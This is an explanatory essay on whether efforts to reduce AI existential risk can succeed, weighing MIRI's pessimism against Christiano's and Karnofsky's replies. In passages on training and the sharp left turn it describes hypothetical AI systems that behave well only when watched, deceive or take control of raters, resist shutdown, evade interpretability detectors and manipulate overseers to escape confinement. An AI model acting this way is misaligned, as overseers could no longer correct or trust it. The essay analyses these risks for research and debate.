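# Why some AI safety researchers think most efforts to reduce existential risk will fail or do harm, and whether their confidence is warranted

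## The dispute and what is being claimed

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A small field of researchers, funders and policy specialists tries to lower that risk, but its members disagree about whether most of their efforts help. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk, described the disagreement in a June 2023 post called *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He listed measures that he thought could help. He wrote that many people considered most of them "doomed, irrelevant or sure to be net harmful", or put the odds of avoiding a catastrophe so low that only something like a plan could offer hope. He had some sense of their arguments, but in most cases not a great one, and wrote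 that he "can't see where many folks' level of confidence is coming from."

Karnofsky has a stake in part of the question. He disclosed in the post that his wife is co-founder and president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and that she owned significant equity in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. His profile at the Carnegie Endowment, where he was later a visiting scholar, includes a similar disclosure. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) and works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety commitments, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. His employer's business and his own job now correspond to two of his 2023 recommendations, a careful AI company and voluntary standards. That doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it gives a sceptic reason to scrutinise those two recommendations most closely.

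### Misaligned AI

Companies train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a large neural network until the network's outputs score well on some measure. Developers can check the outputs, but they know far less about what goals, if any, the network has acquired. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when it could do otherwise without being punished. That last condition causes most of the difficulty, because a system that behaves well only when its supervisors are watching can pass the same tests as one that would behave well anyway.

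*The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one way an AI system with the wrong goals could cause human extinction. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit and home of the best-known pessimists. Companies want AI that can finish long, complicated tasks. Any long task runs into obstacles, so a system that finishes such tasks must be good at getting around them and must keep trying. To such a system, people who want to switch it off or change its goal are also obstacles, and money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal it might have. In a weak system this is a nuisance. MIRI worries about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including scientific and military ones, because people could not win a conflict with it. The argument does not assume that the system hates anybody or has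 feelings.

MIRI and Karnofsky use the word "alignment" for somewhat different tasks. MIRI defines it as robustly directing superintelligent systems at intended objectives. Karnofsky has a more modest first target of building systems that are roughly as capable as a human and would not try to seize control if they had the chance. Those systems could then do much of the later safety work. He thought it plausible that aligning them would be easy, or even no problem at all, and also plausible that it would be fiendishly hard. A method could therefore succeed at Karnofsky's task and fail at MIRI's. When one person calls alignment research hopeless and another calls it promising, they may be talking about different systems.

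### Karnofsky's four kinds of intervention

An intervention, here, is any deliberate effort to lower the risk. Karnofsky sorted the ones he favoured into four kinds:

- Alignment research looks for ways to train AI systems that reliably do what their developers intend, and for ways to catch a system that only appears to.
- Standards and monitoring commit companies, voluntarily at first and perhaps later by law, to test for dangerous abilities and to hold back systems that they cannot show to be safe.
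- A successful but careful AI company keeps up with its competitors while taking the danger more seriously, so that it can pay for safety work, set an example and perhaps spend a lead of several months on making its systems safe.
- Information security makes it hard for thieves, including governments, to steal a powerful AI system once somebody has built it.

Karnofsky called this collection a playbook, or portfolio, as opposed to a plan. He used "plan" to mean a set of steps that must all succeed because failure is otherwise nearly certain. Starting a company takes a plan, because it doesn't happen by default and several identifiable things have to go right. Each measure in a playbook should help somewhat even if people badly neglect the others. Karnofsky preferred a playbook because he thought the chance of avoiding catastrophe with no effort beyond what is already under way was "nontrivial",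 though he added that such odds are obviously not good enough.

### Four separate objections

Karnofsky's sentence about his critics contains four claims. People often shift between them when arguing, and evidence for one may not support another.

Calling an intervention doomed means claiming that it cannot achieve its purpose. Some people say this of information security, arguing that there is no way to protect a powerful AI system from theft and so no point in trying. Judging that claim requires evidence about how attackers get in and whether any defence has kept out a determined government. It also depends on what the critic counts as success. Karnofsky replied that imperfect security might make a theft attempt take months, and that those months could make a huge difference. If he is right, the work is not doomed merely because no defence is perfect.

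An intervention is irrelevant if it works as intended but doesn't change the outcome. Some people think security work fits this description because companies can simply hire ordinary security professionals, which would leave little for people worried about extinction to add. An intervention might also be irrelevant because it delays the danger only briefly. Karnofsky quotes a comment from the researcher Carl Shulman, who pointed out that the effective computing power behind AI grows fourfold or more each year. At that rate, a developer that ignores a safety rule and has one-sixteenth of the leaders' resources reaches the same level of danger in at most two years. Rules against nuclear power or genetically modified crops held back adoption for much longer. Shulman did not conclude that the safety rule is pointless, because another three, six or twelve months might be enough for researchers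 to get alignment working. So a critic who wants to call standards irrelevant has to show both that they gain little time and that nobody could put that time to use.

The charge of net harm is harder to establish, because it requires showing that a measure raises the risk more than it lowers it, once side effects are counted. Standards might slow down the cautious companies and let the reckless ones overtake them. A careful AI company might speed up the whole race. Karnofsky took the second worry seriously. He called helping AI companies the "trickiest and highest-downside" item on his list and saw no failsafe way of deciding which leaders to trust. But he also argued that a company can keep its effect on the pace of AI small by releasing nothing more advanced than its competitors have already released. To answer him, a critic needs some estimate of how large the effect is and how much good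 the company does in the meantime.

The last objection concerns the state of the world more than any particular measure. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1% and a research programme would raise it to 2%. The programme works, changes something and does no harm, but catastrophe is still 98% likely. One person will conclude that humanity needs a plan, while another will say that doubling the chance of survival is an excellent use of a career. Better evidence about the programme would not settle their disagreement, because they would have to argue about the baseline odds and how further effort improves them when they start so low.

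A measure cannot be both irrelevant and net harmful, because a measure that changes nothing cannot raise the risk. A doomed measure can easily be harmful too, as when a safety technique fails but persuades a company that its system is safe to run. The claim that baseline odds are low implies none of the other three claims, since someone can think that the world is in terrible shape and that one particular measure would work very well.

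### Who holds what

The best-known pessimists, MIRI's leaders, are very pessimistic about alignment research but think policy intervention could succeed if governments go much further than they have. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title nearly summarizes its argument. MIRI calls the odds of aligning a superintelligence "extraordinarily low" if somebody builds one in the next decade, which amounts to calling alignment research doomed on that schedule. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response, but MIRI also says a sufficiently aggressive response can avert the catastrophe.

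Soares made the same combination of claims in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, published on 21 October 2026 according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. Asked whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, he said yes, that was how it looked to him. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying of this outcome, "I don't think it's inevitable." The two statements are compatible if the first describes where he thinks the world is heading and the second allows that governments could change direction, which he wants them to do by halting the training of general-purpose AI. His figure is also compatible with MIRI's higher one, because his covers only ten years, while MIRI's has no time limit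 and assumes no aggressive policy response.

Critics of work at AI companies overlap with MIRI but make a different claim, and some of them concede a good deal to the other side. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long pseudonymous post, CA23 (2026) describes the strategy as racing to the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control, pausing to use its lead for alignment research, and then gambling on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that would stop anyone else from deploying a dangerous system. CA23 calls this "deeply flawed", partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. But the post also lists points in Anthropic's favour, including that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. CA23 therefore accepts that a careful company can do some of what Karnofsky hoped for.

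Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that his employer and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives by building systems that could improve themselves. Soares had advised him to consider organising his coworkers instead of quitting, and says he is glad that Coxon ignored the advice. So even Soares did not start from the view that everyone worried about extinction should leave the AI companies. The columnist Parmy Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, asks why an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of AI systems improving AI systems, would be any safer if it started at Anthropic. Her objection to Anthropic's strategy does not depend on the pessimists' odds, which she does not share. She thinks the probability of extinction is deeply uncertain and that cybersecurity and privacy deserve more of the worry.

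People on the other side think partial measures are worth doing, and several of them, including Karnofsky, work at the companies in question. Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced a similar move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, in his case to help design Claude's character. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, but stayed at the company. According to Olson, Anthropic's defence is that slowing down would be good but could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

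The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the verdict on the company depends on how hard the problem is. If the problem is difficult but within reach of Anthropic's methods, the company looks very good, but if it is well beyond them, things look grim for everyone. The same post covers a dispute over whether Anthropic's commitments bind it. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, cites the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped commitments to slow or stop unilaterally when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responds by citing costly decisions that favored caution, such as delaying its Mythos model. Calvin's complaint bears on whether voluntary standards are irrelevant, but does little to show that they are harmful.

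Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, fits neither camp. He is one of the two people whose thinking Karnofsky said he relied on most. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano now thinks that no single existing approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will work out the answer during the intelligence explosion. In the meantime, he wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network.

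People outside MIRI have also called for a plan. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they still agree that civilisation needs a plan that makes sense. "Plan" may just mean a coherent strategy here, which Karnofsky could accept. Agreeing that one is needed does not commit either man to the view that failure is near-certain by default.

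People in this field call a stated probability of existential catastrophe from AI a "p(doom)". In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Prakash Narayanan, a podcast host who debated Shapira, puts his at "literally zero" by 2050. Hubinger gives more than 10% within a decade. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, attributes to Christiano a figure of 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can. MIRI's figure is 90% or higher. These numbers do not all measure the same thing. For example, Narayanan gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one, but he does not count that as doom.

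## The case that the usual interventions cannot work

The technical case for pessimism comes mostly from three documents. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) makes 43 numbered points about why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) applies similar reasoning to other researchers' proposals, and MIRI's *The Problem* restates the argument for newcomers. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the most detailed substantive reply, lists 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky and 27 of disagreement.

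Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that completed one enormous task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't require a proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. He thinks alignment is possible, but doesn't expect people to work out how to do it in the time and number of attempts they have. If they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turned out to work, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to neural networks, which researchers built for decades with a complicated function called the sigmoid before finding that a much simpler one, which just turns negative numbers into zero, worked far better. He expects that when humanity faces its first dangerous AI, its alignment methods will still be the equivalent of sigmoids.

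### One first critical try

The first critical try is the first time somebody runs an AI that is able to take over. Developers can learn from what goes wrong with weaker systems, but a bad enough failure on the first critical try would leave nobody to learn from it or correct it. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having no second try. He believes that with unlimited retries, humanity would work out which ideas were any good within a hundred years.

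Yudkowsky also thinks the leading developer would have limited time to act. He guessed that two years after it becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The leader could stay safe by building only weak systems, but those wouldn't stop the other five. He therefore thinks the leader needs a pivotal act, the single decisive step that CA23 also attributes to Anthropic's strategy. His usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the type of chip used to train AI. He uses the example to show roughly how much power is needed and doesn't recommend doing it. A system with that much power is already past the critical point, and he thinks no system weak enough to be safe could stop everyone else.

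Christiano agrees that there is only one critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often moves from this to the different claim that developers can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thinks they can, for example, build small models of alignment failures and set standards for understanding a network that they can't yet meet. He worries that companies can make valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

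Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree in the same way about deception. Yudkowsky reasons that if we know nothing else about when AI systems will start behaving well in order to fool their developers, we should guess that this happens midway through the sequence of alignment problems. About half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would then first appear after systems had started hiding things. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can see the later problems and work on those too, and if they fail, the later problems make no difference because everyone is already dead. This is a good reply as long as a solution that works in weak systems also works in strong ones. The pessimists have two further arguments that it won't.

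### Training shapes behaviour

Training rewards a system for its outputs, and many different goals could lead to the same outputs. MIRI points out that a system can answer an ethics test the way its developers want without having human values. MIRI compares training to teaching a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns to connect certain actions with the whip, but it does not come to share your wish to stay alive, and it may still eat you if you forget to feed it.

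The main technique MIRI has in mind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the system to produce outputs they would rate highly. This already encourages flattery, and MIRI argues that the technique fails altogether once the system proposes plans or inventions that the raters can't understand. Yudkowsky adds that human raters make predictable mistakes, so a system that learns to predict their ratings learns the mistakes as well. A sufficiently capable system could also get high ratings by deceiving the raters or taking control of the rating process, and no one could tell from the ratings alone that it hadn't done the job properly.

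MIRI and Yudkowsky support the point with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, but the humans it produced don't generally want to pass on as many genes as possible. They want sweet food, sex and many other things that used to go along with having surviving children, and once they had the technology, they invented junk food and contraception.

Yudkowsky expects interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's numbers compute, to help less than people hope. He argues that training a system until a detector stops finding dangerous thoughts partly reduces those thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect. And if developers discover that a medium-strength system is planning to kill them, they still don't know how to build a strong system that isn't. MIRI adds that there is no separate "badness" circuit to remove, because the machinery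 that makes a system persistent and resourceful also makes it dangerous.

Christiano concedes that training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't generally produce an AI that wants the reward, and that, at some level of ability, systems with many different motives would behave well in training because doing so protects their influence. But he thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, since developers can shape a system on purpose. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, they would quite likely have got both, at least across the range of behaviour that humans show today. He also finds it plausible that, if the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it would fail only far beyond current human abilities.

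Karnofsky similarly hopes that a system that has learned from huge amounts of human writing may already have a concept like "do what my supervisor is hoping I'll do", and that a little further training could be enough to make it act on that concept. He thinks this is more likely if people check each step of the system's work, and less likely if they reward it only for the results of long tasks. He guessed that training would move towards rewarding results, and it has. OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed it learned largely from problems with answers that a computer could check. According to MIRI, o1 also pursued its tasks more tenaciously than earlier models did.

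The breeding comparison and the pretraining hope both concern systems near or somewhat above human level. They support Karnofsky's more modest target for alignment but have much less bearing on MIRI's.

### The sharp left turn

In machine learning, a system generalises when it keeps working in situations unlike the ones in training. The pessimists expect a system's capabilities to generalise further than its alignment. Soares calls the moment when this happens the sharp left turn. The system rapidly becomes capable in many areas it never trained on, but the properties that kept it aligned don't generalise to those areas.

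Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect training to produce good reasoning more reliably than good values. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. Since there is one real world, learning pushes every system towards roughly the same accurate picture of it. Goals get no such correction. If a system's goal matches what its developers want in every case they test and differs everywhere else, nothing in training corrects the difference.

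Soares adds that much of a system's ability may not come from training. Modern humans owe most of their technical ability to culture and textbooks, and their genes have barely changed. An AI might similarly build on its own discoveries. The researcher Vivek Hebbar had objected that every step of training teaches a system a bit about how to succeed and a bit about what to aim for, so ability and alignment should grow together. Soares answers that this holds only while the ability comes from training.

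If Soares is right, a method can work for years on weaker systems and then fail. He imagines a researcher scanning mammal brains throughout evolution. The researcher decodes the visual system, and the tools keep working as far as the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the researcher can't use the tools to understand what it is thinking.

Christiano doesn't expect a leap of this kind. He sees no reason, given the foreseeable ways of building AI, why developers would have to align a weak system and then hope that a much stronger one stays aligned, because they can keep training as ability rises. He expects AI systems to improve AI gradually, as human researchers do. He also doubts that a system would hide its abilities for long, since training favours systems that do impressive things. He calls Yudkowsky's position "probably wrong and clearly overconfident",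 but warns that he mostly states his disagreements without argument. His list is therefore more useful for seeing where an informed researcher disagrees with Yudkowsky than for judging who is right. He agrees that little time may pass between weak AI systems and very strong ones.

By 2025 the debate had shifted from evolution to the way AI systems learn. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can come up with ideas, tell which ones make sense without anybody marking their work, and build on those. People who expected a sharp left turn argued that the AI models then available could not do all of this to any significant degree. They thought a system that could would keep changing its own ideas and options until the goals from its training no longer fitted them. Optimists reversed the claim that capabilities generalise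 further than alignment, arguing that it is easier to know what you want than to know how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one, and an AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to powers it acquired later. The pessimists replied that this assumes the system cares about the preferences it has learned, and will keep caring as its picture of the world changes.

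Neither side has won this argument. The pessimists are right that watching models from before the turn can't settle what happens after it. But this also makes their prediction hard to test, since they can say of any well-behaved model that it hasn't turned yet. Their description of what models could do dates from early 2025 and is the part of their case most likely to go out of date. The claim that the turn will be sharp has also weakened. Some people who expect the turn would bet on it taking longer than a single training run, possibly a couple of years, although they also expect developers to waste the time.

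### Where alignment research is expected to break

Soares considered whether each of about a dozen research proposals would keep a system aligned through the sharp left turn. He wrote most of his discussion as imaginary conversations with the researchers and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them.

Owen Cotton-Barratt has proposed training AI systems to be truthful and then asking them whether they are plotting anything. Soares answers that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, which are just carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Truthfulness should be harder to aim at, because it depends on what the operators understand and on what counts as misleading them. He thinks the proposal assumes a solution to the problem it is supposed to help with.

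Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, has worked on eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what an AI system knows but doesn't report. In the version Soares discusses, developers train a second network to read out what the main network knows, so that they can catch the main network when it first considers deceiving them. Soares expects this to fail when the main network starts thinking in concepts the second can't read. If the second network becomes capable enough to keep up, developers have to make sure it reports honestly, which brings them back to the problem of making an AI truthful.

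Eric Drexler proposes splitting the work among many narrow AI services instead of building general systems. Soares thinks either the services will be too weak to matter or one of them will have enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem. Another group hoped to start by getting today's image classifiers, programs that sort pictures, to ask for guidance when a picture is ambiguous. MIRI's Rob Bensinger said that work relates to aligning an AGI as building a safe bridge relates to building a safe elevator.

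Soares is less critical of interpretability and thinks people should put more effort into it. But for it to solve the central problem, the tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, the system would have to be built to be easy to aim, and researchers would have to understand it well enough to aim it. He doubts all three. He also praises John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds end up with many of the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. He doesn't expect this work to succeed, but thinks it would solve a big part of the problem he cares about if it did.

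His pessimism therefore has a lot to do with what people choose to work on. He describes the problem as "normally hard" and predicts "death by problem not assailed". Yudkowsky is gloomier about the field and thinks another billion dollars would mostly produce noise. MIRI made a similar argument in 2025 about a well-funded crash programme. It said that too few people can recognise a solution that won't kill everyone, and that whoever ran the programme would have to pick them out from many others with strong reasons to oversell their ideas.

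Christiano agrees that many alignment projects don't make progress on the key difficulties, but he doesn't think the failure of one version of an idea shows that research on it is hopeless. Future researchers will get to choose the details, and a critic has to show that none of their choices would work. He notes that Yudkowsky readily allows for unexpected ways in which future AI systems might cause trouble, but is much less ready to allow for unexpected ways in which future humans might stop them. Christiano has a similar objection to Yudkowsky's claim about corrigibility, the property of letting people correct you or switch you off. Yudkowsky thinks any system that pursues goals will tend to resist this, since it can't achieve them once it's switched off, and he adds that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow it. Christiano doesn't think a small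 group's failure is much evidence that nobody can do it. He says MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

### Standards, careful companies and security

Karnofsky's other three kinds of intervention mostly gain time or protect a lead, and the pessimists doubt that anyone would use either well. Soares wrote in 2022 that the chance to get the leading AI developers to agree not to race had passed by late 2015. Even if they did agree, he argued, their leaders would need to tell good plans from bad ones, and someone outside the agreement would eventually build the dangerous system. He made a similar argument about government regulation, saying that officials can't tell real solutions from fake ones and that the cost of building an unaligned AGI falls every year. MIRI thinks oversight by the United States and a few close allies would not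 be enough, and wants a worldwide ban with tight control over what people need to build such systems.

But Soares endorsed attempts at both kinds of agreement, and he accepted that an alliance of developers would relieve much of the time pressure. He didn't think the extra time would get the problem solved while almost nobody was working on the core of it. So his view of standards depends on his view of research. If more people took up the central problem, or if Christiano is right about how much experiments can teach, the same delay would help much more. MIRI must accept something like this too, because its proposed ban would last until scientists agree that they can build a superintelligence without destroying humanity, and somebody has to do that science during the ban.

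A similar argument applies to careful AI companies. A company can stop when it finds out its system is dangerous, but MIRI points out that it still won't know how to make the system safe, and less careful companies can carry on. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, a lead of a few months only helps a company that can do something decisive with it. Christiano thinks the search for one decisive act is a mistake. An aligned AI could lower the risk in several smaller ways, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, or taking the opportunities that a misaligned AI would have used to grow. He also thinks that governments would treat a company seeking overwhelming power as a threat to their existence, and that Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond.

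Information security gets less attention from the pessimists. MIRI complains that AI companies are lax about it, but better security wouldn't answer MIRI's main worry. It can keep a thief from taking a system, but it doesn't make the system safe or stop a rival from building another one. If a superintelligence would kill any owner, theft mainly affects who makes the fatal mistake and when. The pessimists also expect confining the AI to fail, because somebody has to read its outputs for it to be useful. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could manipulate those people in ways they wouldn't understand even if they saw them, so he concludes that confinement can work only on relatively weak systems.

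Karnofsky could accept most of this and still want the months that imperfect security might provide. A critic who calls those months worthless needs the earlier arguments about alignment research, because arguments about security don't show that.

### Getting AI systems to do the research

*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), Karnofsky's write-up of a long exchange of messages, considers whether AI systems could align their successors if human researchers are too few or too slow. Soares thinks there are deep reasons why training an AI to do research good enough to matter would be dangerous.

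A commenter on Karnofsky's write-up explains one way this could happen. Good researchers often discover that they have asked for the wrong thing, and then ask why they wanted it and how else they could get it. Suppose developers ask an AI with the same habit to work out corrigibility, and it discovers that corrigibility as they described it is impossible. It will then start looking for ways around its instructions. Its own goal is only a rough copy of what the developers wanted, and the best loopholes are likely to be where the two differ. The commenter gives this argument much less weight than Soares does, and argues that research is less about dropping wrong ideas than about finding useful ones among a huge number of possibilities. Karnofsky said he could imagine being about 70% confident in Soares's view if he had thought about it a lot more, but that few people were in a position to be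 certain.

Even if the AI wanted to help, people would have to judge its work. Yudkowsky argues that humans won't be able to check any AI plan good enough to save the world, because it will depend on facts that only the AI has worked out. Christiano answers that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every area of research and development. He also expects AI systems to help in small ways, such as suggesting ideas and finding flaws, long before they are dangerous. He thinks that by the time they can double the pace of AI research, they can greatly speed up alignment research too. He later retracted a stronger claim, that AI systems would make human alignment researchers obsolete well before gaining a superhuman understanding of much of the world.

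I would expect checking to be easy for some of this work and hard for the rest.

Researchers can rerun an experiment or confirm a flaw that an AI has pointed out. They would find it harder to check an assurance that a new system will behave well in situations nobody can safely test. Christiano himself says that people will have to rely on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions about alignment, because they won't get the usual feedback. An AI's help would be hardest to trust on those questions.

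*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that an AI assistant that helps a company's alignment team can also help the rest of the company build AGI sooner. Aligned AGI is probably much harder to build than unaligned AGI, so it would be surprising if the assistant helped the alignment team more than it helped everyone else. The assistant could still do more good than harm, depending on which parts of alignment turn out to be difficult.

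### Karnofsky's three objections

Karnofsky says people who find his picture hopeless usually rely on some combination of three claims. He finds each claim plausible but less than 50% likely.

One claim is that AI will quickly surpass its supervisors, before anyone has aligned a human-level system. Karnofsky accepts that only months might pass between human-level AI and something far more capable, but he thinks human-level systems could do a lot of work in that time. He also thinks it matters whether the number of AI workers grows rapidly or the ability of each one does, because a million systems at about human level would be easier to align than one system far above it.

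He also hears the claim that AI can't reach human-level ability without having ambitious, misaligned aims, which is close to what he and Soares discussed. He doesn't think we should assume this by default, partly because current training methods aren't clearly set up to produce systems that pursue one goal as hard as possible.

The remaining claim is that attack has an advantage over defence, so a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them. Karnofsky thinks the aligned majority could use its numbers to make itself even safer, for example by finding and fixing security holes or helping to enforce standards.

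Karnofsky rates each claim below 50%, but catastrophe could still be likely. Suppose the three claims were independent, each had a 40% chance of being true, and any one of them was enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one was true would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. With a 20% chance each, it would be about 49%. These figures are probably too high for Karnofsky's case, because he doesn't say that any one claim is enough, and the claims tend to be true together (very fast progress would also make defence harder). But his ratings don't show that catastrophe is unlikely. He claims only that the chance of avoiding an AI takeover without much further effort is above roughly 10%.

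Christiano points out that the same reasoning can also support optimism, because alignment could be easy for any of several reasons and only one has to be true.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

The pessimists' case depends most on the claim that lessons from safe systems won't carry over to dangerous ones. Christiano accepts that there is one critical try, that training doesn't reliably produce the intended goal, and that no current plan is likely to work without a lot of changes. He is still far more hopeful than Yudkowsky, largely because he expects developers to learn and adjust as systems improve. If he is right, most objections to alignment research and AI assistance become much weaker, and the time that standards and security provide becomes more valuable.

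The conclusion also depends on somebody building a dangerous system before anyone knows how to align it, which MIRI's ban is meant to prevent. It depends, too, on the first misaligned system that could try to take over succeeding. If it failed, people would get a warning shot (a harmful but survivable failure that shows them the danger) and another try.

The argument depends less on several of its more famous details. Yudkowsky describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and obtains microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. Christiano finds this very unlikely, because he expects earlier systems either to kill people in more boring ways or to transform research first. Yet he agrees that humans would have very little chance of keeping control if someone ran incredibly powerful unaligned systems. Even if the comparison with evolution failed, developers would still have trouble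 inferring a system's goals from its behaviour. The sharp left turn could take two years, and the result would be the same if every alignment method had stopped working by the end, although the extra time would give human and AI researchers a better chance of finding a method that lasted.

Soares's complaint that hardly anyone works on the central problem differs from the other arguments because it would stop being true if enough people worked on that problem. He wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated lines of research as well aimed as Wentworth's, he would start to think the odds might be in humanity's favour.

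## The case that low odds call for a plan

Some people who accept the technical case for pessimism conclude that only a plan could help now. A plan in Karnofsky's sense assumes that failure is nearly certain by default and that people must reach every one of several goals to succeed. Pessimists argue that when the chance of success is tiny, an improvement that would be large elsewhere barely matters, and that reaching one goal does little good while efforts toward the others are failing.

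### The logistic success curve

The argument about tiny chances comes from Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, in which two fictional characters discuss a start-up that wants to send drones around poor countries to buy and sell goods. Its leader, Mr. Topaz, intends to think about security once the prototype works. Amber, an investor, wants to advise him politely, and says that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable to the countries that need it. Coral, a security expert, answers that hard work doesn't just add ten percentage points. She puts the odds against the project at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%.

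The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 1% chance means odds of 1/99. The log-odds, x, are the natural logarithm of the odds, and solving for the chance of success, p, gives the logistic function:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The dialogue contains no formula, but the standard logistic function fits what Coral describes. Plotted against x, the log-odds of success, the probability of success p makes an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a 50% chance and about 0.01 at a 1% chance. Work that raises x by the same small amount therefore adds about 25 times as many percentage points to a project's chance of success at 50% as at 1%.

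Doubling the odds has these effects at different starting points:

| Chance before | Odds before | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 to 999,999 | 0.0002% | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2% | 1 |
| 15% | 15 to 85 | 26% | 11 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 67% | 17 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Raising a probability from 1% to 50% means multiplying the odds by 99, or doubling them about 6.6 times. Starting from one in a million, it takes about 20 doublings.

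Coral thinks a project with a 15% chance is worth helping, because people could look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%. Going from 15% to 80% multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 23. The same improvement would take a project from 1% to about 19%, which most people would consider a big success, but it would take Mr. Topaz only from one in a million to about 23 in a million. People who call humanity's odds "very low" could mean 1% or one in a million, and the argument against modest improvements is much weaker at 1%.

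When the odds are already low, the curve also makes harm look small. Coral says that if Mr. Topaz rushed because of a competitor, his chance of building a secure system could drop by a factor of ten and still go from 0.0% to 0.0%. Anyone who dismisses a safety measure because it only doubles a tiny chance of survival should, by the same reasoning, worry little about a measure that halves it. Some pessimists call partial measures both pointless and dangerous, but they need an argument other than the curve to show that the measures are dangerous.

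Coral bases the million-to-one odds on a judgement about who runs the company, not on the curve. Coral thinks a really secure system would need three experienced security professionals working full time with high authority, one of them a co-founder. It would also take at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less. An adviser appointed by investors wouldn't have the standing to win arguments, and the person in charge would bargain the advice down. Amber's suggestions all fail because they leave Mr. Topaz in charge. Replacing him with someone suitable might be worth many doublings at once, but Coral warns that the investors would probably choose another Mr. Topaz.

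If AI development resembles the drone company, a plan has to change who makes the decisions or what they are allowed to do. But a reader of the dialogue described a medical-equipment company that gradually improved its security. It made one of its own developers head of security, sent him to training courses and hacker conferences, and let him hire consultants. After some years he could judge the consultants' work and recruit real professionals. This is one anecdote, and the company had years to learn from mistakes it could survive. The pessimists doubt that AI developers will have that chance.

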